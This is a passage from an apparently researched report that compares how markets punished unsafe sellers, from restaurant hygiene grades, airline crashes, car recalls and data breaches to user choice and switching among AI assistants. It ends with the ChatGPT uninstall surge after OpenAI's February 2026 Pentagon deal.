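The most famous result of the Los Angeles study was an estimated fall in foodborne illness. Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that almost always come from food. In 1998 these fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that compulsory cards had cut such admissions by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) found a fall of 13.1% in the first year, which lasted for the next two. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it could identify.

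Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found a different cause. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and admissions had been falling ever since. Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of an epidemic look like an effect of the cards. To check this, they applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not introduced cards in 1998, as if they had, and found almost the same "effect".

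Jin and Leslie's reply (2019) maintains that foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not statistically significant, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have had effects outside the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because grade cards in one county would have had to protect diners in all ten Southern California counties at once and by the same amount. They trace the outbreak mainly to a single egg ranch, and credit the recovery to pasteurisation, vaccination and testing on farms.

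The timing also makes it less likely that the cards caused the drop in admissions. Admissions had dropped by the first quarter of 1998, but on Jin and Leslie's own figures restaurants spent about 85% of that quarter without a card. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument, though their result doesn't prove that the cards did nothing for health. Los Angeles County recorded only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, and the number varies so much by chance that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found salmonella infections fell after the city introduced grades, compared with the rest of the state. The same kind of comparison went wrong in Los Angeles, so this finding needs the same caution.

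Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers moved some of their spending and restaurants became cleaner still stands. It remains unproven whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

### Airlines after fatal crashes

Reputation seems much more likely to reward safety among airlines. A fatal crash leads the news, people learn which airline was involved, most of the victims are its customers, and many routes have a competing airline. If buyers punish unsafe sellers in any market, they should punish unsafe airlines.

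Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, comparing the number of passengers each airline carried afterward with an estimate of how many it would have carried without the accident. They found little or no effect before 1978, when the United States stopped regulating fares and routes. For the 13 accidents after that, airlines lost a total of between 10% and 15% of one month's traffic over four months, or about 1% of a year's traffic, according to Rose's 1991 research review, *Fear of Flying?* Most of the loss came in the first two months, and the estimate was only marginally significant.

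Investors also reacted mildly. After an accident with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and about $12 million in value over the first two days, in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman call this loss quite small compared with an accident's total cost to society. Rose notes that the estimated drop in traffic implies more than $100 million in lost revenue, far more than shareholders seemed to expect. Rose also notes that the traffic estimate is very imprecise because there were few accidents.

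Passengers also avoid a type of aircraft for a short time after a crash. In July 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, whose work Rose reviews, studied travel agents' bookings on 14 routes. About one in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks. Eight weeks after the crash, bookings were back to within 10% of their old level, although airlines did not seem to have cut fares to win people back. Ten years earlier, another DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Researchers compared passengers' choices on 18 routes in the six months before and the six months after that crash and found no systematic change.

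Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, offer a reason for this forgetfulness. Crashes are the only definitive safety information that passengers get, and they are so rare and seem so random that people assume all airlines are about equally safe. That assumption may be reasonable, since an airline that has had one crash in ten years is not obviously more dangerous than one that has had none. Similarly, a user who checks fifty answers from an AI assistant can't say much about its error rate. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, noted in 2020 that the last fatal crash of an American airliner had happened a decade earlier, which left passengers with almost no information for comparing the safety of American airlines.

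Airlines became safer anyway, and Rose reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after it. Regulators seem to have contributed more than passengers did. In 1978 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Insurers may also have helped. In another study that Rose reviews, Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an accident caused by pilot error raised an airline's insurance costs by about $10 million in total, an increase that accounted for a third to a half of the fall in its share value. Moses and Savage are less convinced that insurers helped, because insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. Savage notes in a later book chapter that airlines rarely compete openly on safety.

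Financial health seems to matter as well. In Rose's own study of 35 airlines, a five-percentage-point higher operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal accidents. This fits Klein and Leffler's idea that reputation can discipline a firm only if it has profits to lose, but a shortage of cash for maintenance would produce the same pattern.

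The Boeing 737 MAX is the most prominent recent case, and passengers played a small part in it. After two crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for twenty months. Boeing's airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019 because airlines could not take delivery of a grounded plane. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newer MAX in flight, and the travel site Kayak said that use of its filter for excluding the model rose fifteenfold. Using a filter takes little effort, and a fifteenfold rise from a small number can still be small, so the increase is better evidence of alarm than of lost bookings.

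### Cars: crash tests and scandals

Nearly all car owners are unable to judge their car's crash protection even after buying it, but public testing lets buyers look up part of this information. The effect on sales is difficult to isolate, because a carmaker that strengthens the frame usually changes the styling and engine in the same redesign. The effect on manufacturers is easier to see. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. The first eleven cars tested were all from the more expensive end of the market, and only three received a passing grade. Manufacturers then redesigned their cars to do better on the test.

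In 2016 the institute took seven small sport-utility vehicles with good ratings in that test and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn a good rating. Carmakers had improved the driver's side, which the institute tested, and often left the passenger's side weaker. The institute began rating the passenger's side soon afterwards.

Scandals have had uneven effects on sales. In January 2010 Toyota stopped selling eight models in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick. Its US sales fell by 16% that month and 9% in February, compared with a year earlier, then rose by 41% in March after it offered interest-free loans. Part of the January fall was due to having fewer cars to sell, and part of the March rise was due to a weak market in early 2009. Toyota's share of the US market still dropped from about 17% in 2009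 to about 15% in 2010, a larger and longer loss than any in the airline studies. The fault affected cars then on sale, and buyers could get a similar car from Honda or Ford.

General Motors' American sales rose by about 5% in 2014, the year it recalled 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The company's own compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the fault. The affected cars were mostly older models that GM no longer made, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, so a person buying a new car in 2014 could reasonably think it didn't have the problem. Buyers learned something worrying about the company's conduct, because its engineers had known about the switch for years, but they learned little about the cars on sale.

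In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that hid illegal levels of pollution, which harmed people other than the buyers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann et al., 2019) found that the scandal also reduced the American sales of BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which regulators had not accused. Buyers did react, but they partly blamed German carmakers as a group, which is the problem of shared blame from the previous section.

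### Data breaches

Personal data is the closest digital parallel, because customers can't inspect how a company stores it. In December 2013 the American retailer Target announced that thieves had stolen details of about 40 million payment cards. Target's comparable sales, which exclude newly opened shops, fell by 2.5% that quarter, and the company said business had been better than expected until the announcement. Comparable sales rose by 3.8% in the same quarter a year later. Customers could shop elsewhere, but few lost much money because banks refund most card fraud.

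Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, compared a retailer's customers whose details had leaked with those whose details had not. The affected customers spent less afterwards, though the most loyal were the most forgiving. Many of the affected customers also moved their purchases from the breached sales channel to the retailer's other channels, so the retailer kept some of their business.

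Even this modest pressure disappears when the people harmed are not the customers. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced a breach that exposed the records of about 147 million people, including many Social Security numbers, which criminals use to open accounts in other people's names. Equifax earns most of its money from banks and other lenders that buy credit reports. The people in its files had never chosen it and could not leave, so they could hardly boycott it. Its revenue was about $3.4 billion in both 2017 and 2018, although lawsuits, regulators and large security costs hurt the company.

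### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. A campaign to delete Facebook spread quickly.

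A survey a few months later suggested a large reaction. Perrin (2018), in *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook*, reported a Pew Research Center poll in which 42% of adult American Facebook users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, 54% said they had adjusted their privacy settings, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. These groups overlapped. But the poll had no comparable figure from before the scandal, and a person can delete the app and keep using the website.

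Facebook's own counts, however, show no large, lasting departure of users. In the United States and Canada, it had 185 million daily users in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the last. In Europe, the number fell from 282 million to 278 million by the third quarter, then returned to 282 million by the end of the year. Facebook attributed the dip to new European privacy rules, though the Cambridge Analytica scandal may have contributed. Daily user counts don't capture reduced use, since someone who cuts her visits from an hour to five minutes still counts.

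Facebook users had a reason to stay that diners lack, since their friends were on Facebook and would not all move at once. The obvious substitutes, Instagram and WhatsApp, belonged to the same company. The harm was also hard to notice, as few people could point to anything that had gone wrong for them because a consultancy had their profile.

Pressure on Facebook came from elsewhere. It restricted what outside apps could collect, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. Before the public heard of Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had already closed the route the quiz used, which was access to friends' data.

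### Saying and doing

Economists separate stated preference, what people say they value, from revealed preference, what their choices show. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) compared the two in a real setting. In 2014, 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in a study that offered them $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked the students about their attitudes to privacy and then observed their choices.

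In one test, the researchers asked all the students for friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of them a free pizza in return. Students who got the offer were much less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, whether or not they had said they cared about privacy. The students were giving up their friends' privacy, so the result concerns harm to third parties at least as much as self-protection.

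The students also had to choose a digital wallet for the money, and the wallets differed in who could see their transactions. The order of the wallets on the screen affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences. Some students also read reassuring text about encryption that was irrelevant to the risk, and they then took fewer steps to avoid surveillance.

The wallet results suggest that people care a little about privacy and that a small obstacle is enough to stop them, though a sceptic would say they don't mean what they say about it. If effort puts people off, a prominent, simple label could change a good deal, but if they don't care, clearer information would change nothing. The Los Angeles diners fit the first explanation, since they ignored hygiene until they could check it at a glance. Neither case settles the matter for privacy, and students who had just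 been given $100 may have been unusually relaxed.

### What went with a lasting change

The table sets the cases side by side. The entries on visibility, blame and alternatives are judgements.

| Case | How buyers learned of the problem | Traceable to one seller? | Who bore the harm? | Comparable alternative? | What happened to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded restaurants, 1998 | A card in the window at every visit | The grade, yes; an illness, seldom | Diners | Yes | Moved towards A grades in the months measured |
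| Airlines after crashes, 1978–85 | News | Yes | Mostly passengers | On many routes | Small loss, mostly over in two months |
| Toyota, 2010 | News and recall letters | Yes | Mostly drivers and passengers | Yes | Sharp fall, and a lower market share for the year |
| General Motors, 2014 | News and recall letters | Yes | Mostly people in older cars | Yes | Total sales rose |
| Target, 2013 | News and bank letters | The theft, yes; a later fraud, seldom | Mostly banks | Yes | One weak quarter |
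| Equifax, 2017 | News | The theft, yes; a later fraud, seldom | People who were not its customers | Not for the victims | Revenue held steady |
| Facebook, 2018 | News | Yes | Users and their friends, in ways hard to feel | No | No lasting fall in daily users |

Demand changed little where the harm fell on someone other than the current buyer, or where buyers had no comparable alternative. Even when the harm to buyers is visible and traceable and they have a good alternative, their response may not last. The airline cases meet these conditions reasonably well, and passengers still came back within weeks.

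The grade cards also differed from the other cases in a way the four questions don't cover, because they graded every restaurant on the same scale and diners saw them again when choosing where to eat. A crash or a scandal gives people one alarming fact about one company and no information about its competitors, and the fact fades as new stories replace it. None of these studies measured whether the cards still influenced customers years later. News of an AI failure is more like news of a plane crash than a grade card, because it tells users little about how the other assistants compare.

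Sellers sometimes improved a great deal even when few buyers had switched. Restaurants became cleaner over a revenue difference of about 5%, and carmakers strengthened the parts of their cars that a well-known crash test would hit. Airlines became safer even as passengers forgot the last crash. Regulators were inspecting them, and insurers were paying the claims.

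## What do people choose AI products on, and how easily can they switch?

People report choosing AI assistants mostly for ease of use, useful answers and other people's recommendations. Few see anything like the hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows that let Los Angeles diners compare kitchens.

### What users say they choose on

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked users of seven AI assistants why they had adopted each one. The survey collected 388 responses in late 2025, and its main sample is the 237 people who took it after DeepSeek and Mistral were added. Respondents rated the importance of nine reasons from 1 to 5, separately for each assistant they used: value for money, answer quality, the ability to handle images and other media, interface design, speed, suitability for work, word of mouth, a discount, and agreement with the assistant's policy on censorship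 and content.

| Assistant | People who rated the reasons | Highest-rated reason | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 139 | Interface design (4.06) | 3.78 |
| Claude | 45 | Suitability for work (3.84) | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek | 41 | Word of mouth (4.02) | 3.78 |
| Grok | 26 | Censorship and content policy (3.69) | 3.50 |

ChatGPT's users rated its interface well above the quality of its answers, which scored 3.55. Claude's users rated its suitability for work and the quality of its answers (3.80) within a few hundredths of each other. With groups this small, a gap of that size is not meaningful.

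Safety was not on the list. The closest item was censorship and content policy, which ranked first only for Grok. Awan and colleagues conclude that Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive, so users who chose a product on this basis seem to have wanted looser rules.

The survey had no questions about safety, so it can't show that users are indifferent to it. In response to an open question about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 38 of 170 people named invented facts, 26 named censorship or needless refusals, and 5 named sycophancy. Neither privacy nor harm to other people was among the ten most common themes, but the question was about what frustrates users, and harm to a stranger does not frustrate them.

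Awan and colleagues also asked paying subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 30 would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The answers from 18 Claude subscribers were similar, with 4 expecting to switch to a competitor. Only about one in five subscribers across both groups expected to switch, even though a price rise affects all of them and is about the easiest change to notice. A safety problem that most subscribers never hear about would presumably lead fewer to switch, although a scandal can anger people in a way that a higher bill does not.

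The researchers recruited a convenience sample through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, so the respondents were not typical users. Nearly 80% used an AI assistant daily, and more than a quarter were software developers. They probably know more about the differences between assistants than most users do, and try more of them.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed a broader sample of 1,999 American users in June 2026, recruited from an online panel and weighted to match the age and education of AI users nationally. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. For programming, though, Claude was the main assistant for 33%. People evidently notice which assistant suits a task and choose accordingly, at least where they can check the result, as programmers often can.

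### Worry about AI and the choice of an assistant

Polls of the general public find a great deal of concern about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it too slow. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and about six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. The share of adults who used ChatGPT still rose from 34% to 44% over the previous year. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves, and the most likely to use it.

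These questions concern AI in general, so the answers can't show whether worried people choose more careful companies. They are more relevant to whether worried people use AI at all. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) covers the 51% of adults in the same survey who never use chatbots. Of these, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about how companies would use their personal information, and 45% distrust of the answers. People who avoid all chatbots withhold business from both careful and careless developers.

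A careful developer would not find it easy to win over non-users. Only 5% of Pew's non-users thought they were very or extremely likely to use a chatbot within a year. F-Secure (2026) reports that 51.4% of non-users would stay away even with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security software, so it has no obvious reason to play down the value of a guarantee.

Zou found that more than 80% of people who use assistants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their own assistant learned from those conversations. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, got a similar result in its 2026 survey, *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, where 53% did not know or were not sure that AI companies train on conversations.

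Zou thinks that lack of information explains the gap better than indifference does. She counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as deleting the chat history or paying for a more private plan. Knowing the assistant's training policy went with 0.34 more measures, while each additional point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more. Knowledge looks stronger partly because it is compared with a single point of concern. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale is about 0.67 measures, twice the figure for knowledge. Some people may also have learned the policy only after opening the privacy settings to protect themselves. Still, the 60% who don't know the policy probably can't reward a company for a better one.

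Trust has little to do with which assistant people mainly use. Zou asked respondents to rank the providers by trust, and of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Yet about eight times as many people mainly used ChatGPT as mainly used Claude. Trust was much higher among people who had used a product. Of Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou describes this as trust earned through use, though she accepts that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. People who use an assistant mostly learn how its answers read and whether they help. The dot-counting experiment showed that people can go on trusting a faulty adviser, so trust that grows with use is weak evidence of safety.

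### What would people pay for a safer assistant?

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features, and the researcher works out what each feature is worth to them. Zou's respondents each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also choose neither. The plans varied in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

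Removing human review raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. This implies that people would pay about $11.20 a month to avoid human review. By the same method, they would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

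These sums are large beside a subscription of about $20, and they probably overstate what people would pay. Respondents paid nothing in the experiment, and only 18% of them had ever paid for a more private plan. The experiment also presented each plan's features as facts, whereas a real subscriber has to take the company's word that nobody reads her conversations.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 participants choose, for real money, between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35 coins. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, participants had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins later. A comparison group faced the same possible loss as a random surcharge, without any leak.

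When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half of each group chose the AI. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the share who chose the AI was 56% in the comparison group, 42% among those who risked a leak of their preferences, and 34% among those who risked a leak of their age, gender and income. A vague threat to their data put people off more than a precise one. Most safety risks of AI assistants are vague in this way, but the experiment had only one provider, so people could only accept the risk or decline the service.

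Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because at any higher price a buyer would do better with the standard basket. Participants who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, compared with 13.6 among those who had not used it.

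Erlei and colleagues see a strong demand for transparency in these bids. But 15 coins is also the middle of the permitted range, so people who were unsure and picked a number near the centre would have produced much the same average. Participants in the comparison group bid about as much to escape the surcharge as the others did to prevent a leak, which suggests that most participants were paying to avoid losing money. The clearest sign that privacy itself mattered is that people who learned their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, or 6 cents, while those who had only lost the lottery did not.

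*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) looks at payment for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee, but trust was not significantly related to the size of the fee. The median monthly fee was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, although bad advice about mental health could do a user a lot of harm.

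All three studies concern privacy, trust or the user's own money. Nobody appears to have published a sound choice experiment that puts a price on a safer or certified model, or on safety for third parties, so any figure for what users would give up for safety is a guess. Such an experiment could follow Zou's design and have participants spend real money on plans that differ in how often the model helps with fraud, or in whether an independent auditor has certified it.

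### Using several assistants at once

In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4% of the 170 people with complete answers had used two or more assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues take this multi-homing as evidence that switching is almost effortless, since a user can open another browser tab. But they did not measure how hard switching is, and a person can use a second assistant without giving up the first.

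Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, in line with the other survey, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

Multi-homing helps users who want to punish a developer, because they already have an alternative and know what it can do. It also lets them compare answers. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then went back to ChatGPT to judge the result. Someone who does this regularly will catch mistakes that a user of only one assistant would miss.

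The same habit weakens the punishment. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant spends nothing there, while a user who is annoyed with one assistant may move her emails to another and keep the old account for everything else. By Zou's figures, 25% of ChatGPT's users pay for it themselves, 7% have a plan from an employer or school, and the other 68% pay nothing. Suppose 100 users in these proportions read about a scandal and move half their questions to a rival. If nobody cancels, the company keeps all its subscription income and spends less on answering questions. If the 25 who pay for themselves all cancel a $20 plan, it loses $500 a month. The 68 free users have no subscription to cancel. Losing them may still hurt the company, because they are possible future subscribers, an audience for advertising and often a source of training data, but that damage comes later and is harder to trace to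 the scandal.

### What keeps users where they are

An assistant that remembers its user becomes more useful as it collects information with each conversation, and a rival starts without that information. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* said he kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it knew he loved birds, whereas "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) compares this reason to stay with having friends on a social media platform.

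Habit matters too. Among ChatGPT's users in the survey by Awan and colleagues, the 72% who had started with it gave it an average satisfaction of 4.16, against 2.82 from those who had tried another assistant first. People's first product may set their expectations, or those who came from another assistant may still have preferred it, but we can't tell which from the survey. Zou asked people how far habit and switching costs explained their choice of assistant. Among the major assistants, Claude's main users gave habit the lowest score, 3.3 out of 5, and Gemini's gave switching costs the lowest, 2.9. Even these lowest scores suggest that switching costs are modest but not negligible.

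Some people never chose their AI assistant. Google builds Gemini into its browser and its messaging app, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another one in ten weren't sure whether they had. People who want to avoid those summaries have to ignore them or change search engines, and they may not think of themselves as customers of an AI company. People can install a different assistant from the one that comes with their phone, but those who don't care enough to look for one will end up with the default.

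At work, the employer often chooses the AI product. Only 28% of the paid Copilot plans in Zou's survey were personal, with employers or schools supplying the rest, while 79% of paying ChatGPT users paid for themselves. An employee who distrusts the company's assistant can use it less or complain to her manager, but she can't cancel the contract. The manager who can cancel it may judge safety better than she can, like the firms in Tsoy's model that bear the cost of accidents, and cancelling can move thousands of users at once. But the contract is usually bundled with other software, and the manager has little reason to weigh harm to people outside the firm.

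### Taking the chat history along

In 2026 several companies built tools that let users carry their history to a new assistant. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways to do this. A user can copy a ready-made prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers about her, and she pastes that summary into Gemini. She can also download her complete chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, upload the file to Gemini, and continue her old conversations there. As of April 2026 Google did not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to people signed in with a work or school account.

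Anthropic's Claude has a similar tool, but it imports only the summary. The import can take up to 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms* reports that the tool appeared just as the Pentagon was dropping Anthropic in favour of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

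Companies have much more reason to make joining easy than to make leaving easy. OpenAI tells users to allow up to seven days for an export of their ChatGPT data, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Uploading the data to Gemini can take another day, so moving everything can take more than a week, during which the user will probably keep using the old assistant. The delay may have technical or security reasons, and users can start using a rival without the export. But it affects the heaviest users most, because they have the most data to move, and they are also the most likely to be paying. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that online services could go back to using people's own data to lock them in, because doing so is profitable.

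Switching also raises a privacy problem. Google saves imported chats and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models, so a person who leaves another company over how it handles data gives Google the same data if she imports her chats. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, built a free demonstration tool called Selective Memory that addresses part of this problem. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer, flags conversations about subjects such as health or money, and lets her decide which to keep or black out. It also requires her to install the programming language Python, which will put off most people.

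### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain to the company, an authority above it or the public, which he called voice. Most economic work on the lemons problem is about exit, which is easy for users of AI assistants.

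Companies learn little from a cancellation alone. Unlike a complaint, it doesn't show whether the subscriber objected to the company's contract with an army, disliked the new interface or found a better tool for making pictures. Companies can ask customers why they are cancelling, but this misses users who only move half their questions to another product.

Hirschman also pointed out that when every seller has the same fault, competition may only move disappointed customers from one seller to another. Suppose two developers have ten million users each, and each loses half a million to the other after a scandal. Both still have ten million users and no reason to change. This is more likely when users can't see safety, because they learn little from a scandal about the product they are switching to.

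Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, moved their goods to the roads, and the railways had other income. The people who follow AI safety news closely are probably also the ones who already use a second assistant. If they leave quietly, the developer is left with users who know less and complain less.

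He thought loyalty could help, because a customer who is reluctant to leave has more reason to speak up. A user with two years of stored conversations is in that position if she blames the company for what goes wrong, but many users may not. In F-Secure's 2026 survey of 1,500 chatbot users in the United States and Britain, 89.5% felt that checking the answers was their job. Someone who takes that view and acts on a false answer is likely to think she should have checked it, so she neither leaves nor complains.

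People harmed by an AI product they never used cannot switch away from it. Someone defrauded with an AI assistant's help is in the same position as the people in Equifax's files. If she finds out which assistant the fraudster used, she can still complain to the developer, a regulator, a court or a newspaper.

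## Did users leave ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, and did it last?

On a weekend at the end of February 2026, a great many ChatGPT users were angry that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had agreed to supply its models to the US military. Hours before the deal, its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, had lost a contract for refusing the military's terms. The story led the news and users could easily switch to free substitutes, so they have seldom had a better opportunity to act on what they learned about a developer's conduct.

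### From a campaign donation to a military contract

Some people were already boycotting ChatGPT before the Pentagon deal. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* dates the start of the QuitGPT campaign to early February 2026, when supporters began urging ChatGPT users to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and move to another assistant. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, used an OpenAI model to screen résumés.

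Anthropic's dispute was with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the department used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis. But Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until Friday 27 February to provide full access.

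Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* for Euronews that Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract. Trump then said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI had its own agreement. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said OpenAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected (Engadget, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). A few hours before OpenAI announced its deal, Anthropic had repeated that no amount of intimidation would change its position on the two uses.

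On 4 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation affected only customers who used Claude directly in work for the department. Ordinary users could still use either assistant.

### What OpenAI signed, and what it changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defends the deal and quotes the contract. OpenAI said its technology must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes decisions automatically. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and have its own security-cleared engineers involved. It argued that these terms protected people better than any earlier contract for classified work, including Anthropic's.

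The contract's wording was looser than the list. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. QuitGPT's organisers took this to mean that OpenAI had accepted killer robots and mass surveillance. OpenAI replied that a model running in the cloud could not power a fully autonomous weapon, and that the contract tied the department to the laws and policies in force when it signed.

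On 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI published an addition to it. The original text had forbidden "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new text forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and extends the ban to personal data that the government buys from commercial sellers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* says that obvious loopholes remained. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" do not rule out surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else.

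The addition covers surveillance but leaves the weapons clause unchanged. Surveillance of Americans could affect OpenAI's own customers, while autonomous weapons would mostly threaten people abroad who have never paid for ChatGPT. It would make sense for customer pressure to work better on surveillance than on weapons, though the department may simply have been more willing to compromise on surveillance.

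TechSpot says the backlash prompted the change. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and does not mention cancellations. Given the timing, customer pressure was probably part of the cause, but journalists, politicians and OpenAI's own staff could have pressed for the same thing that weekend. Three days is also too short for a company to learn how much revenue it will lose. If customers influenced OpenAI, they probably did so by complaining loudly while they could easily leave, a mixture of Hirschman's exit and voice.

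### The weekend in app data

The most quoted number comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported for the company that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's level. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls on either day, so the increase can't be converted into a share of users. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous thirty days.

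As in the Facebook boycott, some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website. Deleting the app also does not cancel a paid subscription.

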